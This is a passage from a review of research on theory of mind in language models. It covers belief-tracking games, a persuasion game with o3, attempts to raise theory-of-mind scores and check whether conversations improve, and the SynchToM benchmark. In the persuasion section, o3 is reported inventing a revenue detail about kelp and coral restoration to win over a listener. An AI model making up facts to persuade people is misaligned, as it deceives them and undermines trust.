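A value of 0 means that failing the questions does not predict failing to act, and 1 means that a model that fails the questions always fails to act. For Sonnet, the value is 1 − 0.306 / 0.475 = 0.36. Gemini scores 0.32, Opus 0.15 and GPT-5 0.09. The researchers conclude that the questions have fair predictive power for the middle three models but not for GPT-5. This division is less clear than it seems, since failing the questions lowered GPT-5's success rate by nine points and Opus's by only seven.

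GPT-5 failed a fifth of the acting tasks, so a shortage of failures to predict is unlikely to have hidden a link. Adding harder tasks with four or five basic goals lowered GPT-5's lift to 0.05. Slater and colleagues suggest that its training as an agent may have made it better suited to tasks in that format.

The two versions may also differ in what they test. They have the same goals, but the questions are about a story that the program wrote, while an acting model picks its own route and can choose one that is easy to follow. Each model also attempted each version only once. If GPT-5 made random slips, its results could vary between attempts at the same acting task, and no set of questions could predict them well. Without repeated attempts, it is impossible to tell how much such slips contribute to the weak relationship between the question and acting results.

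The matched versions still help to locate the failures. When Gemini passes the questions but fails to act, it can follow those beliefs in a story, so the failure more likely comes from planning, such as achieving one goal in a way that undoes another, or from not remembering earlier moves. The benchmark doesn't separate these two causes. The Haiku models did well on the true-belief controls but passed at most 10% of the false-belief question sets, so their trouble probably began with following the beliefs.

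### Ask, tell or pass

A smaller game can separate belief tracking from the choice of action more cleanly. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) put models in a team of two against two opponents. The players watch objects move between containers and see one another leave and return. At the end, one player has to say what a container holds, and a correct answer earns a point. Before that, the model can ask or tell a player something, with a half-point penalty for either, or pass without penalty.

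Suppose the teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves. An opponent then swaps the apple for a ball, and the teammate will have to say what is in the bag. The model should pay to tell the teammate about the ball, but pass if the teammate saw the swap.

Ackerman tested 28 models. The best recent ones were nearly perfect when they could reason in writing first, but models older than GPT-5 did no better than the 50% expected from chance when they had to act immediately. Ackerman then gave some of the better models a version of the task that replaced the story with a list of what each player knew.

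| What the model has to recognise | Story | List of who knows what |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the teammate knows | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| Whether the teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Whether the other player is a teammate or an opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |
| Whether the model itself lacks information | 53.2% | 91.9% |

With the list, models nearly always acted correctly on a teammate's true or false belief, so they understood the rules and payoffs well enough. But they often misjudged what to do about an opponent even with the list, which suggests that they had trouble choosing the action.

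Another version kept the stories but asked about knowledge directly. Six models identified a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time. The question covered only false beliefs, while many of the wrong actions came from telling a teammate something they already believed correctly, so the high score doesn't establish a large gap between knowing and acting. The models scored only 61.5% when asked whether their own information might be out of date. Their failures to ask for help therefore began with not recognizing this possibility, before they chose an action.

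Ackerman also tested memory. Extra irrelevant events had no consistent effect on the models that acted at once, but extra changes in what someone knew or believed lowered their scores, which is good evidence that these models were tracking knowledge. Recent reasoning models do so well in these short scenes that their failures in a long household task are unlikely to come from a complete inability to work out what a partner knows.

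### Persuasion with and without a model of the listener

Persuasion seems to require theory of mind, since a good argument depends on what the listener knows and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested this with a game about three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine facts, four of which the target doesn't know.

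Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. In the printed example, two facts win the target over: A speeds up development, which the target likes, and C makes AI less safe. But if the persuader also reveals that B increases both speed and trust, the target chooses B. Every game has this structure, so saying nothing fails and so does saying everything. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, with repeats allowed, wins with probability

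P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both useful ones. The probability peaks at 7.5% when n is 6.

The persuader sees what the target knows and values in the "revealed" condition, but has to find this out in the "hidden" condition. The target is either a bot that answers questions honestly but never volunteers anything, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person with their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

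| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| Bot | OpenAI o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| People playing a role | OpenAI o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | OpenAI o3 | 43% | 94% |

o3 could work out what to say to the bot when it could see the bot's values and knowledge, but not when it had to discover them. When these were hidden, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. In one game, o3 opened by praising option A for increasing development speed and public trust. It didn't ask about the bot's preferences until its fourth message, and then learned that the bot disliked both effects.

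Moore and colleagues interpret this as a lack of planning theory of mind, the ability to use an understanding of someone's mind to plan how to change it. They acknowledge that weak multi-step planning, poor memory or a mismatch with such an unhelpful partner could also explain the result. The comparison between conditions shows that o3 struggled to find out what it needed and use it, but does not show why. The bot may also have missed some of what it was told, because it relied on GPT-4o to recognise facts in the persuader's messages. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o overlooked 8 of the 34 that contained facts.

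o3 succeeded far more often and asked far fewer questions when its targets were people. In the hidden role-play games, it won 51% of games while asking an average of 0.4 questions per game. The researchers calculated that it would have won 2% if the bot had heard the same facts and made the choice instead.

Part of this difference arises because the bot kept its earlier choice when two proposals were equally good for it, whereas a person might switch to please the persuader. People also volunteered their views, which o3 could have used without asking. o3 may therefore have had a model of its listener even though it asked few questions.

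But o3 also used methods that would work on almost anyone. When arguing for an ocean-energy plan, it told one person that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral, although the game had specified only that the plan was good for marine life. Such a detail may convince a listener who cares about the sea whether or not the speaker has thought about that listener.

The 94% in the last row is 17 wins in 18 games. The researchers excluded 78% of the games in that condition because the target's first choice didn't match the values the target had given in the survey. When they put those games back, o3 no longer did significantly better in the revealed condition than in the hidden one, though it still beat human persuaders in both.

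Persuading someone therefore does not by itself show mentalizing, even when the persuader is human. In the hidden role-play games, people won 34% of the time, but the facts they revealed would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games. Against the real bot, where easier methods did not work, people asked more questions and won 29% of the time.

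## Whether higher scores improve conversations with people

People mostly use language models for things like help with an essay or advice about a bad week at work, so a theory-of-mind score matters to them only if models that score higher also help them more. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (2025) called for tests that take account of users' needs and experiences. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment so far in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*. They applied four methods meant to raise scores on stories to two models from 2024, and measured whether the models' conversations improved.

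### Four methods, rewritten for dialogue

Two of the methods are prompts. Foresee and Reflect tells the model to predict what the user will need next and decide what to include now. Perspective-taking, adapted from Wilf and colleagues' *Think Twice*, tells it to estimate what the user knows, wants and may have misunderstood. The other two train the model, one by supervised fine-tuning on ExploreToM's stories and the other by reinforcement learning. The latter comes from *TOM-RL* (2025), which used it to bring a 7B model to 84.5% on Hi-ToM. Gong and colleagues applied all four methods to Llama 3.1 8B, but could not use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o.

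All four were designed for stories about other people, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to be about the user and replaced the main character's name with "I" in the training stories. The altered training data is not always grammatical (one question begins "In which room does I think"), and it still consists of stories, so a model trained on it gets no practice in following what the person it is talking to believes.

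The table shows the scores before and after. The Hi-ToM scores come from a first-person version of the benchmark. ChatBench measures how often a conversation ends in the right answer to an exam question. The last two columns are average ratings on a ten-point scale.

| Model and method | Hi-ToM | ChatBench | Counselling | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 83.2% | 7.37 | 7.36 |
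| Foresee and Reflect | 50.7% | 83.4% | 7.58 | 7.54 |
| Perspective-taking | 51.3% | 82.6% | 7.58 | 7.42 |
| Fine-tuning | 52.0% | 83.3% | 7.40 | 7.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 71.4% | 7.37 | 7.45 |
| Foresee and Reflect | 38.8% | 71.0% | 7.39 | 7.50 |
| Perspective-taking | 37.5% | 69.9% | 7.49 | 7.53 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.1% | 69.6% | 7.36 | 7.39 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 70.8% | 7.38 | 7.39 |

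The reinforcement-learning row has no Hi-ToM score because that method trains on Hi-ToM stories. On a first-person version of ToMi, reinforcement learning raised Llama's score from 60.5% to 80.6%. Perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' ToMi scores, Llama's to 58.0% and GPT-4o's from 74.3% to 73.4%.

Most of the gains on stories were therefore small. GPT-4o gained at most three points on 1,200 Hi-ToM questions, and some of that could be chance. We can't learn much about the effect of higher scores from an experiment that barely raises them. Only reinforcement learning produced a large gain, and it did so on only one model.

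### Mathematics, code and editing

None of the methods significantly improved performance on what Gong and colleagues call goal-oriented tasks, which have a measurable result. In ChatBench, simulated users talk with the model about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. GPT-4o with Foresee and Reflect gained 4.3 points on the moral questions, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The fine-tuned Llama lost 6.6 points on physics, the only significant drop. But with 42 comparisons on ChatBench, chance alone would produce about two significant drops.

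The other two tasks were writing code and editing documents, with 100 cases each. Llama's pass rate on code changed by between about −4 and +1 points. With so few cases, the test could easily miss a real improvement. For example, if about half the programs passed, the test would detect a true ten-point gain less than half the time.

Theory of mind may also help little with these tasks. Someone who asks a model a physics question mainly needs a correct answer about physics. A better guess at what the user believes would help only if the user had described the problem badly or misunderstood part of it.

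### Emotional support

The methods did better on 600 conversations about mental health and personal problems. The ratings covered seven qualities, including listening, empathy, safety and ethics. Foresee and Reflect significantly raised GPT-4o's scores on all seven in both sets of conversations, and raised the overall rating by about 0.2 points. Perspective-taking raised GPT-4o's listening score in counselling by 0.49 points, the largest gain on any quality.

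For Llama, perspective-taking raised the overall rating by about 0.1, but both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did harm. Ethics ratings on the counselling set fell by 0.27 points after fine-tuning and 0.35 after reinforcement learning. On the emotional-support set, they fell by 0.16 and 0.40, respectively. Safety ratings fell less consistently. They dropped by about 0.1 on the emotional-support set, but the fine-tuned model's rose by 0.16 on the counselling set.

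Gong and colleagues conclude that improving theory of mind makes models more empathetic. A simpler explanation is possible, because the Foresee and Reflect prompt also includes an instruction to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone", which could raise an empathy rating by itself. A control prompt with only that instruction would have distinguished between the two explanations.

The gains don't suggest that better scores on stories caused better support. For GPT-4o, fine-tuning brought the largest gain on Hi-ToM and the smallest average gain in support, while Foresee and Reflect did the opposite. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's ToMi score by 20 points but didn't significantly improve its overall counselling rating, and it lowered the emotional-support rating.

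### What 100 people preferred

Automatic ratings may reward things people don't care about, so Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people online. Each chose one of six topics, such as a breakup or trouble sleeping, and had a three-round conversation about it. In every round, participants ranked anonymous replies from the different versions of either GPT-4o or Llama, and the conversation continued from the reply they ranked first.

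| Version | GPT-4o, average rank | GPT-4o, ranked first | Llama, average rank | Llama, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.53 | 21.9% | 3.09 | 19.2% |
| Foresee and Reflect | 2.48 | 29.1% | 2.97 | 23.8% |
| Perspective-taking | 2.43 | 26.5% | 2.88 | 23.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.56 | 22.5% | 2.98 | 22.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | – | – | 3.08 | 11.3% |

The prompted versions had slightly better (lower) average ranks, but the participants hardly agreed with one another. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. If 50 people ranked the replies at random, W would average 0.02, so both groups agreed no more than random rankers would.

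The researchers calculated that 50 people per model were enough to detect a W of 0.10. With four versions, that corresponds roughly to one version beating each of the others 70% of the time. The study would probably have missed a version that won 60% of the time, though an improvement of that size might still be useful.

People may have seen differences between the replies and still agreed little, because they brought different problems and so ranked different replies. They also had different preferences. In their comments, some liked sympathy before advice, while others wanted a short list of things to do.

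Several comments described failures of mentalizing. Participants complained that models "just jump into solutions" without asking about the situation, or repeated advice the person had already tried. Some thought it was "overkill" to suggest a crisis line to someone who had only mentioned feeling down. None of the four methods reliably fixed these problems.

Three rounds may also be too few for a better understanding of the user to matter. Each conversation continued from the best-ranked reply, so a participant could switch between versions from one round to the next. This meant the study compared single replies more than whole conversations. It did not cover goal-oriented tasks, for which Gong and colleagues used simulated users.

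### Raising a score and predicting from one

This experiment tests whether raising a model's score improves its conversations. It does not test whether a model that already scores higher is likely to be the better conversation partner, which is what someone choosing between two models needs to know. A model trained on generated stories may learn the generator's rules without treating users any differently, but the scores of models without that training may still predict how they behave.

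Mentalizing could still be useful in conversations even if raising a benchmark score doesn't improve them. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) tested AI partners in a game where a person and the AI had to reach the same one of two goals before time ran out. In an experiment with 300 people, an AI designed around people's beliefs about its intentions did better than one designed only around their behaviour. The AI was built for that game and never took a theory-of-mind test, so the result supports modelling a partner's beliefs but doesn't validate any benchmark.

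To find out whether scores predict outcomes, researchers need to correlate the two across many models. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It tested 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 datasets about pragmatics, which is understanding what people mean beyond their literal words. The models' average scores on the two groups of datasets correlated at 0.68. After accounting for model size and type, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two tests of general language ability did.

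This is encouraging, because understanding what people mean is part of any conversation. But both sides of the comparison are multiple-choice tests, so a model good at choosing among written options will tend to do well on both. No comparable study seems to have correlated many models' theory-of-mind scores with how well people do in conversations with them.

*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on household collaboration and calendar scheduling tasks with added information asymmetry. It scored beliefs, decisions and execution separately, and found that these abilities diverged across six model configurations. Six configurations are too few to estimate a correlation well, and a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

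### How a narrow range hides a link

A correlation also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose theory-of-mind scores correlate at 0.6, across all models, with a measure of how well conversations go. The scores then account for 36% (0.6²) of the variation in that measure.

Now suppose a researcher tests only leading models, whose scores have a standard deviation 30% as large. If a one-point difference in score still means the same difference in outcome, the part due to scores shrinks to 0.36 × 0.3² = 0.032, while the rest stays at 0.64. The correlation becomes

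√(0.032 / (0.032 + 0.64)) ≈ 0.22

For a full-range correlation r and a spread reduced to a fraction u, the general formula is

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The link still exists, but it is much harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a study would need about 20 models if the correlation is 0.6 and about 160 if it is 0.22.

Leading models often score close together. The four stronger models in Slater and colleagues' tests were within eight points of each other on the questions. Their order on the questions didn't match their order at acting, but over such a narrow range this is weak evidence against a link over a wider one. Tsvilodub and colleagues' correlation of 0.68 comes from models that differ enormously in size. By the same formula, it would fall to about 0.27 among models with 30% of the spread. A correlation like this could help someone choose between a very small model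 and a large one, but would be much less useful for choosing between two of the best.

### How general ability creates a false link

Comparing a wide range of models creates the opposite problem. Theory-of-mind scores could correlate with good conversations even if mentalizing contributed nothing, because general ability could explain the correlation, as it could for the rankings on ToMBench.

Suppose general ability correlates at 0.8 with both the theory-of-mind score and the quality of conversations, and the two have no other connection. They will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The usual correction is a partial correlation, which estimates the link between two measures among models of equal general ability. Here r is the observed correlation, and a and b are the correlations of the two measures with general ability:

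partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With an observed correlation of 0.68 and these illustrative values of 0.8, only (0.68 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.11 would be left.

Tsvilodub and colleagues controlled for model size, fine-tuning, and language ability, which they measured with tests of grammar and of whether one sentence follows from another. The theory-of-mind tests require a model to understand short stories, so its average score on them may measure its general ability better than the language tests do. If so, that average would predict pragmatics better even if the model had no special social skill.

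Studies of people working with AI would need a similar control. In the meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the strongest predictor of whether AI improved people's performance was whether the person or the AI did better alone. People with AI outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. So if users solve more problems with a high-scoring model, researchers first have to check how many of those problems the model could have solved alone.

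The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that neither larger models nor standard improvements to reasoning reliably improve strategic behaviour in social settings. A single score for general ability may therefore predict such behaviour poorly, and a good theory-of-mind test could improve the prediction.

### What the tests predict in people

Gong and colleagues argue for theory of mind in AI partly on the basis of research on people, which has found modest links between theory of mind and social behavior. Imuta and colleagues' 2016 meta-analysis of 76 studies found that children aged 2 to 12 with higher theory-of-mind scores helped, shared and cooperated more. The average correlation was 0.19, so the scores accounted for less than 4% of the differences between children in this behavior.

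The best-known study of groups, by Woolley and colleagues in 2010, gave small teams a range of tasks, from puzzles to negotiations. Team performance had a correlation of 0.26 with members' ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes, and 0.15 with their average intelligence. Gong and colleagues cite this study as evidence that social sensitivity matters more than individual intelligence, but with fewer than 200 teams, chance could explain the difference between the two correlations. In 2014, Engel and colleagues found that the eyes test predicted team performance equally well when teams worked online. This is relevant to chatbots because it suggests that the link doesn't depend on seeing a partner's face.

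People's theory of mind may also affect how much they gain from AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study by Riedl and Weidmann in which people's theory of mind predicted how well they solved problems with an AI, but not how well they solved them alone. The estimated benefit of AI for someone with a theory-of-mind score of zero was −0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.84 to 0.70, which is too wide to establish that such a person gains nothing. The study measured the users' theory of mind, and a model's may not have the same effect.

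If tests for people typically reach correlations of 0.2 to 0.3, a correlation of 0.6 for language models would be surprisingly high. A few extra points on Hi-ToM should then improve conversations only slightly, and a study of 100 people would probably not detect the improvement.

### Users who are wrong about the facts

A test could come closer to real assistance by using the kind of false belief users bring to a model. *Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SynchToM, a set of 390 cases in which a user misunderstands a situation and asks for help that would make sense only if the misunderstanding were true.

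In one case, a home cook making Chinese hot pot tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were a stock cube. When it won't dissolve, the cook blames too little heat or stirring. InternLM 3, a small open model, addressed the problem as the cook saw it, suggesting egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste mix. GPT-5 corrected the cook's underlying belief by explaining that the paste is a dipping sauce.

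The cases cover software, education, cultural differences and personal preferences. The model receives the user's request and up to ten steps of what the user tried and what happened. It must then explain the user's belief, describe the user and give a solution. The table shows the percentage of checklist points that some of the 11 models earned for the belief and the solution, averaged over the four areas.

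| Model | Belief, no steps shown | Belief, ten steps | Solution, no steps shown | Solution, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.0% | 69.4% | 46.6% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5% | 65.9% | 48.2% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.7% | 52.6% | 35.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.1% | 55.4% | 32.0% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26.1% | 33.5% | 11.9% | 30.7% |

Seeing the user's steps improved the solutions much more than it improved the explanations of the user's belief. Ruan and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can solve the problem without understanding the user. That is plausible, because the steps also contain evidence about the facts. For example, a programmer's failed fixes help a model find the real bug even if it doesn't work out what the programmer believes.

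To test whether beliefs matter for the solution, the researchers gave three models correct descriptions of the user's belief, the user's background, or both. Solutions improved, most of all with both, and got worse when the descriptions came from other cases. This is good evidence that accurate information about the user is useful, but weaker evidence that a model's skill at inferring beliefs makes its help better, since false information would mislead almost any reader.

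Across the 11 models, the average belief and solution scores after ten steps correlate at 0.96. Differences in general ability could explain much of this correlation, because the models range from small open ones to GPT-5. The two scores also come from the same response and the same judge, Qwen3-32B, which was one of the models tested. When GPT-5.2 served as a second judge, its solution scores exactly matched Qwen3-32B's only half the time, though 88% were within one point.

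Ruan and colleagues also tried to improve mentalizing directly by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on similar cases, rewarding it for getting the belief, the user's background and the solution right. After ten training steps, its solution scores rose by two to six points in all four areas. The largest gain was in cultural cases, which the training data did not include, but the belief score there fell slightly. Because the training also rewarded good solutions, better mentalizing may not have produced the gains.

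Language models wrote and checked SynchToM's cases, and the simulated users were instructed to keep their false beliefs when an attempt failed. A real cook might give up on the idea sooner, or argue with the correction. The conversation also ends with the model's answer, so GPT-5 gets credit for identifying the dipping sauce without having to persuade the user to stop stirring it.
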